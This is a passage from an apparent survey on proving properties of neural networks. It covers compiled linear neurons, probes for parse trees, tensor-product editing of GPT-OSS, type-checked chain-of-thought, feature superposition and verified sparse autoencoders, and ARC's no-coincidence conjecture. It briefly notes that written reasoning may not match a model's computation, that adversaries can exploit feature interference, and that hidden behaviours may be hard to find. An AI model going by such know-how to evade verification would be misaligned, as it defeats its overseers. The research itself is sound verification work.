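QP = (QT⁻¹)(TP),

so the same overall map can be divided into different pairs of steps.

The effect of small errors in a program's code may reveal more about its algorithm than its outputs do. We can embed the codes of Turing machines, which are idealised computers, in a smooth space of noisy codes. Two machines with the same outputs can then have neighbourhoods with different geometry. This link between geometry and algorithm applies to Turing machines and does not provide a way to read an algorithm from a trained network.

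### Cajal

Linear logic also underlies Cajal, a small typed programming language presented at the POPL conference in January 2026. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) translates Cajal programs into matrices, which act as layers without a nonlinear function.

The compiler turns the type of true-or-false values into a two-dimensional space, with true = (1, 0) and false = (0, 1). One dimension would not be enough. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would have to send both numbers to 2, which multiplying by a single number can't do. With two dimensions, a function from truth values to truth values becomes a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are its outputs for true and for false.

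A conditional compiles to a weighted sum. If the condition has the vector (a, b), then "if condition then p else q" becomes ap + bq, which equals p when the condition is true and q when it is false. The type system requires a program to use each variable exactly once, because using one twice would multiply it by itself. For example, "if x then x else false" would produce a², which no matrix can compute.

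Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that a complete program with a true-or-false result evaluates to true exactly when its compiled neurons output (1, 0), and to false exactly when they output (0, 1). The theorem does not extend to programs whose result is a function. "Return x", "return not not x" and "if x then true else false" all compile to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no one can tell from the matrix alone which program produced it.

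The matrices don't carry their types either. A matrix with four rows and two columns could describe a function that returns four numbers, or one that returns a 2-by-2 matrix, which describes another function. The entries are the same in both cases, so the compiler must record the intended type separately, much as wires carry the types in a diagram of typed boxes.

The correctness theorem also guarantees less when compiled neurons are connected to learned ones. A learned network might supply the condition (1.3, 4.7), which is neither true nor false. The conditional then returns 1.3p + 4.7q, a mixture that the original program never produces. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues argue that the compiler should count as correct here if the whole network learns its task well, which only experiments can establish.

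In one experiment, a network had to return any image of the digit 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The researchers built this conditional into one version and had an ordinary network learn the whole task. Both had 627,200 weights to learn, and the version with the built-in conditional learned faster. The result is useful for training, but the proof covers only the conditional the researchers wrote.

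*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) added whole numbers and loops. It represents the number n by an infinite list with a single 1 in the position for n. A working network must truncate the list, so it can run loops exactly only up to a fixed number of steps.

### Parse trees in trained networks

Smolensky's scheme and Cajal show that people can design vectors and matrices to hold structure, but not whether ordinary training produces anything similar. Artificial grammars are a good place to check because the right derivation is known.

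A context-free grammar generates sentences by replacing symbols with sequences of symbols, for example "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase". The replacements form a parse tree, which is a derivation of the sentence. A sentence may have several parse trees. In "I saw him with the binoculars", the tree determines who has the binoculars.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on text from artificial grammars without showing them any parse trees. Linear probes could still recover which hidden symbol each stretch of text came from and where the stretches ended. A standard parsing method builds a table of such facts. Each entry records that a certain symbol can generate the text between two positions, and the method combines entries for short stretches into entries for longer ones. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers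 via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer can hold this table in its neurons, and *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction for transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Both theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but neither shows that training finds them.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed how this computation emerged during training. The transformers had to predict the last token of sentences from a grammar with three levels of rules and 1,872 possible tree shapes. A single shape allows about 10¹⁶ sentences, far too many to memorise.

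The prediction error fell in steps, each coinciding with another hidden symbol becoming readable to a probe. Symbols needed for longer contexts became readable later. In the fully trained networks, the most abstract of the tested symbols became readable around the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction. Parley compares this to a classic algorithm that first builds possible symbols from the words, then uses the rest of the sentence to reject the wrong ones. Networks trained on a single tree shape needed only one layer per level of the grammar.

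The timing suggests that the networks use these symbols, but Parley did not change any of them to test this. The tests also cover only three of the 13 hidden symbols in one tree shape, and Parley did not study how the vectors encode them. To certify a derivation, someone would need to recover every step and prove that the later layers depend on it.

### Editing a language model's symbols

McCoy and colleagues did change the symbols. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's activations are approximately a tensor product that has passed through a linear map:

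activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Here f ⊗ r is the bound pair, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input has, and training finds the vectors for them along with W and b. They then replace the network's activations with the approximation and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

They first tried this on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, the approximations preserved the right output at least 97% of the time on average. The approximations failed when every letter had the same role.

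The main test ran GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input in all 25 layers. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task, as long as the roles described positions in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and each token's vector also held the earlier tokens.

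To test individual parts, they subtracted one bound pair from the activations and added another. With the input −2 + 3 × −4, for example, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit to the activations | Intended output produced |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
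| Change which function a piece of code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so most of these examples were above average. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the part also changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers changed only the edited token's vectors, edits to a symbol worked almost as well, but edits to a position worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to spread information about structure over many tokens.

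The model might instead have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some combinations out when they trained the approximation. If the combinations were unrelated, the approximation would have a 1 in 6 chance of placing three new ones correctly by guessing. The approximations did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

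However, the experiments do not show that GPT-OSS derives the structure the way the role labels suggest. The researchers' program assigns the roles, so it does the parsing before the approximation begins. McCoy and colleagues say they are studying the form of the finished representations, not how the network produces them. They also don't claim that their tensor product is the only one that fits. Roles that give an item's position from both ends of a list can reproduce roles that give it from one end, so a tensor product that fits well may include distinctions that the network does not make.

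The best roles don't always match a parse tree. McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for the full stop after a sentence in seven language models, using a separately trained decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. Roles based on word order fitted these vectors better than roles based on grammar. But in GPT-OSS, edits worked on two grammar tasks when they followed sentence structure and mostly failed when they followed only word order. The information in a vector may depend on the task and on which token the vector belongs to.

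The decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are noisy versions of an exact symbolic structure. They call this view limitivism because it holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit without ever quite becoming them. The approximations may also do better for a simpler reason. They receive the correct words and positions as input, so they can restore information that the real vectors have partly lost.

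For a certificate, the difference between the approximation and the real activations matters most. Zhang and McCoy report that their tensor products explain about 94% of the variation in activations in small networks that copy or reverse lists, but for the language models they say only that the figure is above 60%. The unexplained variation may be harmless on the inputs they tried, but a proof would still have to bound its effect.

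Fodor and Pylyshyn's original concern also remains. McCoy and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn structured representations only for combinations that appear in its training data. If so, a correct account of its activations on familiar sentences would not guarantee anything about new ones.

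### Type-checking written reasoning

Another approach checks the reasoning that a language model writes down, rather than its activations. In the *Typed Chain-of-Thought* experiments, GPT-5 turned school arithmetic problems into short programs that list the numbers, their units and the operations. A type-checker rejects invalid steps, such as adding dollars to a number of objects, and looks for a chain of valid steps from the problem's numbers to the answer. The method takes the most common answer among the runs that pass, and gives no answer if none do.

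The test used 199 problems. A baseline that asked only for answers got 19.6% right.

| | Relaxed check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Problems with at least one accepted run | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| Accepted runs with the right answer | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Rejected runs with the right answer | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The strict check solves fewer problems because it leaves more of them unanswered. The comparison with the baseline exaggerates the benefit of types because the baseline didn't write out any steps. The reported 35.7% accuracy without certification, from a vote over all runs, is also puzzling because 762 of the 1,200 runs counted in the paper (63.5%) had the right answer.

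Passing the check is useful evidence that an answer is right, but it does not guarantee it, since 43 of the 514 strictly certified runs were wrong. Types exclude only some mistakes. For example, one problem describes a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones. The right calculation is 6 × 20 + 67 = 187, but 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 is also well typed, because every number is a count.

The check establishes even less about what happens inside GPT-5, because the checker never receives the activations. In 19% of certified runs, less than half of the typed program agreed with the reasoning the model had written in ordinary language.

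*Typed Chain-of-Thought* acknowledges that a model's written steps may not cause its answer, and suggests that the same method could in principle be adapted to activations. That would require a proved rule for translating activations into typed steps, and evidence from interventions that those steps produce the answer.

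## What do overlapping features do to a certificate?

Translating activations into typed steps requires reading separate features from a single vector. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up part of another, like the crosstalk between roles in a tensor product.

Superposition is common in large networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

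### Three features in a plane

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a case with three features in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, multiplying the activation vector by the first direction gives the reading

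y₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2,

and the other two readings follow the same pattern.

| Strengths | Readings |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exact when only one feature is active. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading, and in the third row the second feature's reading falls to zero. Three equally strong features cancel, which leaves the same activation as when no feature is active, so no method can tell these two cases apart.

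We can recover more by subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying the results by ⅔. This gives the exact strengths whenever at least one feature is inactive. In the third row, the smallest reading is −0.7, so the two active features have strengths ⅔(0.8 + 0.7) = 1 and ⅔(−0.1 + 0.7) = 0.4. A certificate that features are recoverable must therefore specify the method of reading them and the domain it covers, such as "at most two features are active".

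### Worst-case and typical interference

Suppose that the dot product of any two directions is between −0.1 and 0.1, and that 100 other features are active at strength 1. In the worst case, their contributions to the reading all have size 0.1 and the same sign, so the interference is 10, ten times the strength of the feature we want to read. If the signs are random and independent, most of the interference cancels and its typical size is 0.1 × √100 = 1. With k active features, the worst case grows in proportion to k and the typical case in proportion to √k.

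A proof has to allow for the worst case, which is also why errors compounded in the proofs about networks that find the largest number. For a known set of directions, the worst case is easy to calculate by adding up the 100 largest overlaps. But this sum may correspond to a combination of features that no input produces. Lowering the bound would require proving which combinations can occur.

Arranging the directions better can reduce their overlap only up to a point. The Welch bound implies that among 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.036. One replacement network for GPT-2 has these sizes, with about 74 features active at a time. Multiplying the largest overlap by 74 gives a worst-case bound of at least 2.6, while 74 overlaps of 0.036 with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3.

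We can also ask how many dimensions are enough. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if one linear map must read every combination of k features accurately, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and a combination fixed in advance. Without other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is at least

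(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where m is the number of features. For a million features, with 100 active, an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. To guarantee the same error for every combination by limiting pairwise overlaps, we would need at least 38,500. With 200 active features, the figures are about 30,600 and 138,000.

The guarantee that needs fewer dimensions assumes that the active features are chosen before the directions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer with random directions that computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. It shows that if someone can choose the active features after seeing the directions, the required number of dimensions rises to the order of k² log m. An attacker is in this position, because a deployed model's directions are already fixed. Those directions are also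 learned, not random, so a theorem about random directions does not directly apply.

The worst case therefore matters in practice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that natural inputs keep interference manageable because they activate few features, but that an attacker can combine features in ways natural data never does. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks when superposition formed, though that paper makes only tentative claims about how much superposition explains attacks on real models.

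Random tests can miss rare failures. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, the layer made no errors on 4,096 random draws, although the expected number of errors per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is so high because failures are extremely rare, but when one happens, an enormous number of outputs are wrong at once.

### Proving that combinations stay distinct

A proof could show that different combinations of a few features always give clearly different activations, without specifying how to read the features from those activations. A standard condition for this is the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of at most k feature directions to have nearly the length it would have if the directions were at right angles. The three directions at 120 degrees fail this condition for k = 3 because their sum has length 0.

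Suitable random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability, but that doesn't certify a particular set. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) proves that certifying the property is NP-hard. Checking every group of directions is infeasible, since 24,576 directions contain about 2 × 10³⁷ groups of ten. Faster methods exist, but *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011) notes that in n dimensions they cannot certify the property for groups larger than the order of √n, even when it holds for groups up to the order of n. For 768 dimensions, √n is about 28.

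### Computing with overlapping features

Networks also have to compute new features, which takes far more neurons than storing them. The number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n, if small overlaps are acceptable. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. In the paper's main task, the network receives true-or-false features and computes m′ ANDs, each true when both features in a chosen pair are active.

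The proof for networks that make no errors is a counting argument. One architecture must be able to compute the m′ outputs in any order, with only its weights changing. There are m′! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights of 8 bits each. If the weights form a single square matrix, the network needs about 1,520 neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors.

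The bound helps judge how far a flexible model could be compressed, but it doesn't limit what a particular trained layer computes. Shi and colleagues point out that it applies to an architecture that can handle the whole family of lists, and that a network for one list can be much smaller.

Overlapping features don't rule out exact proofs. Adler and Shavit also construct networks with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons that compute any of these lists without error, and one such network can feed another without errors building up. But the construction assumes that very few features are active at once. Allowing v active features multiplies the required network size by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of inputs. When v is 10, v2ᵛ is 10,240.

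A regular structure can also make checking cheap. In the simplest version of the layer studied by Li and colleagues, each AND adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with 1.5. For a given input, all the ANDs are correct exactly when these three conditions hold:

- The two highest readings of inactive features add up to at most 1.5.
- The highest reading of an active feature and the highest reading of an inactive one add up to at most 1.5.
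- The two lowest readings of active features add up to more than 1.5.

With a million features, these comparisons replace about 500 billion separate checks. They also give a safe limit on how far the activation can move before any AND fails. The shortcut works only because all the ANDs share the same readings. It covers one input and the area around it.

Trained networks sometimes learn similar arrangements. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Cracking the code*, trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs were active in any of eight pairs. They found from the weights that inputs 3 and 11, which are a pair, activate six of the neurons that favour the answer "true", while inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, activate only two. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50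 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. They report that each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The same design trained with squared error instead of L^4 loss handled half the features and ignored the rest.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs layers that compute more pairwise ANDs than they have neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, it also shows that every pairwise AND can be read from suitable random layers. A proof that an AND can be read from a layer would therefore not show that training made it readable.

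### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so researchers estimate them with replacement networks. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rebuilds an activation vector h from a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero:

z = φ(Eh + b), SAE(h) = Dz + c ≈ h.

Here φ is a ReLU or a similar function, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors. Each column of D is one feature's direction. An SAE describes what a layer contains. A transcoder has the same form, but it approximates an MLP's calculation by predicting the MLP's output from its input.

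A proof that the "pathogen" feature is inactive would be about an entry of z, which the language model never computes. The model uses h, including anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. A replacement, like a circuit, can also be perfectly stable without being faithful. In an extreme example from Ladner and Althoff, the replacement's biases keep the same harmless features active on every input. Even an accurate replacement may lack a feature that matters for safety.

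Passing common evaluations doesn't rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. Vompa suggests that a model may also use features too densely packed for a standard SAE to recover, because the SAE reads features in a single, almost linear step, whereas a transformer can refine its reading over several layers.

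### Feature overlap under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are in five families of language models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, paraphrased them and recorded the activations at a chosen word. They made minor paraphrases by replacing one earlier word with a synonym, and major ones by having a language model rewrite the sentence. At each layer, they drew the smallest box that contained the recorded activations. They then searched the box for a point where the 20 strongest features differed as much as possible from those of the original sentence.

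The table gives the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over layers.

| Model | Replacement | Minor paraphrases | Major paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
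| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means about 5 do. A stronger search might find less overlap.

However, the search can find points that are not activations of any sentence. If two vectors of 768 numbers differ in every position, the box around them has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of these are real activations. In the pathogen example, the permitted changes were as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the biological features disappeared at a point that the search found inside the box, and no sentence may produce that point.

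Some of the instability may also come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, so a faithful replacement should sometimes change its features too.

### The certified gap

Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the difference between each replacement and the part it replaces. For an SAE, the certificate guarantees that no entry of h − SAE(h) exceeds δ in absolute value, for any h in the box. For a transcoder, it bounds the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's in the same way.

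In layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified gap for the SAE was less than 1, about as much as the paraphrases themselves can change the activations. The gap was larger in later layers. Direct searches also found larger differences there, so loose proofs don't fully explain the increase. The certified bounds can still be much larger than the differences found by searching. For major paraphrases in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the medians were 1.9 and 0.19, respectively.

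A box weakens the advantage of sparsity. In GPT-2's layer-6 SAE, about 74 features are active on the original sentence, but 8,433 could be active somewhere in the box. The verifier has to allow for each of them, even if they are never active together.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained this SAE with a penalty on the size of the verifier's error set. The certified gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell to 14. But the median bound was still about 50 for each number in the activation, even though the typical box extended only about 0.7 on either side of its centre. In boxes that extended 0.1 on either side, retraining reduced the median bound from 320 to 95, but in boxes that stayed closer to the original activation, extending only 0.01, it raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

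Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features. They count a feature as guaranteed if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. This test is stricter than necessary, because another feature may reach its highest value at a point where the first is also high. Bounding the difference between the two features directly would be at least as good and might guarantee more features.

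The proofs also treat each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff built each box from activations they had recorded at that layer, because bounds carried through the whole model became too loose. No proof shows that the activations from an unrecorded paraphrase stay inside the boxes. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every output of one block falls inside the box for the next, but at GPT-2's layer 6 the box was about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the bound on the SAE. Lean has checked the steps they added to the verifier's method, but their soundness proof relies on the underlying verifier.

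### Features that are not single directions

All these calculations assume that a feature is one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, a reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. That direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so a certificate would have to specify a plane and each day's position in it.

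The certificate would also have to specify what the points between the days on the circle mean. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether they represent times of day in Llama-3.1-8B, so that late Monday would lie close to Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

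Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. On ordinary web text, activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. They conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states rather than a continuous scale.

If they are right, the certificate should define a region around each day and prove that later layers treat every activation in that region as the same day. Proofs may be easier within these regions because small changes have little effect there. A proof about the whole circle would have to include stretches that ordinary text does not seem to reach, where the model is more sensitive.

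Treating the days as seven independent features makes the interference bound larger than necessary, because it allows several neighbouring days to be active at once. If exactly one day is active, choosing the highest of the seven readings always gives the right answer. A type with seven possible values would build the restriction to one active day into the certificate, but someone would have to prove that this holds for the network. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that left the day uncertain between two options, the activation mostly moved along the lines from the centre to the days rather than around the circle. This supports the restriction but does not prove it.

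## Must a short, checkable explanation exist?

Many of the methods described so far fail on large networks because their bounds are too loose or their searches take too long. Better methods might solve this, but it is also possible that no short certificate exists. Three questions need separate answers:

- Does a short certificate exist?
- Can anyone find it in a reasonable time?
- Can a computer check it quickly?

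Producing evidence about a network and checking it can differ in difficulty. A record of the network's output on every possible input is simple to produce but far too long to check, while an input that triggers a hidden behaviour is easy to check but may be very hard to find.

### Short proofs and short counterexamples

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions by which answers have short certificates. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Does this network ever produce a forbidden output?" is in NP because an input that produces one proves a "yes". The same input proves a "no" to "Is this network safe on every input?", so that question is in coNP.

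Certifying safety requires short proofs of "yes" answers to questions in coNP. Such proofs would always exist if NP = coNP, but most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If so, then for any sound proof system, some networks meet their specification but have no short proof that they do. This argument does not show which networks these are, and they might be nothing like the networks people train.

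### The no-coincidence conjecture

We might still hope for short evidence that is weaker than a proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, we expect about 10% of the digits of π to be 3s. If the true figure were 11%, there should be some explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Here a circuit is an arrangement of logic gates, not a part of a neural network. It is reversible if every gate is, so two different inputs never give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and let P(C) be this property:

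No input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

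One circuit with the property flips every bit. If its input ends in n zeros, its output ends in n ones. The advice could be that the circuit flips each of the last n bits once and does nothing else to them.

### Why the property is an outrageous coincidence

A random reversible circuit with enough layers should behave much like a random shuffling of all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also does. On average, we would expect 2ⁿ such outputs. The chance of none at all is about

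(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this chance is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, with each gate drawn from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits for n = 20, so if they behaved like random shufflings, we would expect none of them to have the property. Some do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, so they must have some structure that a random shuffling lacks. According to the conjecture, short advice can always reveal this structure.

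### Simpler versions that failed

ARC's researchers first considered ordinary circuits that take n bits and return one bit, and the property of always outputting 1. This choice had two problems. Many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant function, so it is not surprising when one always outputs 1. V could also ignore the advice, try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

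They next considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a random function gives all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, because they can discard information and become constant. Reversible gates solve this problem because they never discard information. ARC would revise the statement again if somebody found another trivial verifier.

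### The 99% condition

V may accept circuits that lack the property, so it is not sound in the sense used for proofs. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. When an input ends in n zeros, only its middle n bits affect the last n bits of the output. That leaves 2ⁿ cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none does, so that the circuit has the property, is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property. If the circuits have no further structure that V could use, it will also accept many that lack it.

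Without this tolerance, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as any problem in coNP, because any ordinary circuit B that reads n bits and outputs one can be converted into a reversible circuit that has the property exactly when B never outputs 1. (ARC's post states this condition the wrong way round, but its conclusion is right.) The reversible circuit receives three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It changes nothing if B(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1.

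The 99% condition makes V's task easier, because V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in some way that might produce the property. For example, V could accept any circuit with a noticeably unusual mix of gates, since nearly all random circuits have an ordinary mix.

The conjecture will be hard to prove or refute. If NP = coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists, so the conjecture is true as long as the property is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. No proof, refutation or revision seems to have appeared in 2026.

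### What the conjecture would mean for trained networks

A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights. ARC regards this as a surprising property of the weights and expects some structure in them to explain it. The conjecture is a simple test case for the general belief behind that expectation.

Even if the conjecture is true, certificates for trained networks might still be out of reach. We would know that V exists, but we would still have to find it, and the advice might be impossible to find. V could also accept a network that produces the forbidden output, because its acceptance is not a proof. People might not understand the advice either. ARC wants a computer to use it to estimate risks, and does not assume that people could follow the important structures inside a network.

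ARC's researchers say they might lose faith in their approach and look for another if the conjecture is false. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argue that its failure would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. That seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. It fails if each verifier misses some of them, even if those circuits are very rare.

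Researchers disagree about whether a short, checkable explanation is likely to exist. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, is sceptical and suggests in *Theory and AI Alignment* that a random network with such an unlikely property might usually have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center takes the opposite view, but admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it. Both positions rest mainly on intuition.

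### Random neural networks as a test case

Because reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random neural networks that behave like random functions, so that an equally unlikely property would also be a surprise. They found that the choice of nonlinear function determines whether random networks behave this way.

Take two inputs and a network with random weights. Over all the possible weights, the values that a neuron receives for the two inputs have some correlation, which changes from layer to layer. If it is 0 at one layer, then at the next it is

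(average of σ(z))² / (average of σ(z)²),

where σ is the nonlinear function and z follows a standard bell curve. For ReLU, this is 1/π, or about 0.32, so even unrelated values become correlated. The result is 0 only if σ has an average of zero. Subtracting about 0.399 from ReLU gives it this average, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, already has it.

If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, successive ordinary ReLU layers raise it to 0.61, then 0.68, and on towards 1. Layers with the shifted ReLU lower it to 0.43, then 0.36, and on towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero.

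They then restate the conjecture for tanh networks, but the printed version contains a slip. Its networks take n values, each 1 or −1, and return n numbers. The property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. For a random network, each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of making them all negative, so about 37% of networks have the property. V would have to accept all of those while accepting no more than 1% of networks overall, which is impossible. In the version Aaronson gives, the networks take 2n bits, which brings the chance of having the property back down to about e^(−2ⁿ).

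The test case has other limits. The proof uses an approximation that omits some small effects of finite width, and the networks must generally be exponentially wider than they are deep. Their outputs are also further from independent than those of random reversible circuits. The test case excludes ordinary ReLU, which many real networks use. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

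### Certificates that exist but are hard to find

Cryptography gives an example of a certificate that exists but is infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling a program so that it still computes the same function, but no efficient observer can tell which of several equally long programs for that function it came from. If two programs compute the same function by different mechanisms, as networks A and B do, their scrambled versions would not reveal which mechanism each started with.

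Yet a short certificate exists, consisting of the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. Whoever scrambled the program can provide both, and a checker can repeat the scrambling and compare the results. Anyone who has only the scrambled program has no feasible way to find this certificate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes, as a solution, recording structure as it enters the weights during training. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a version of the matching sampling principle, ARC's proposed standard for mechanistic estimates, in which an "explaining" program runs alongside training. The program receives the same random choices as the training process and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

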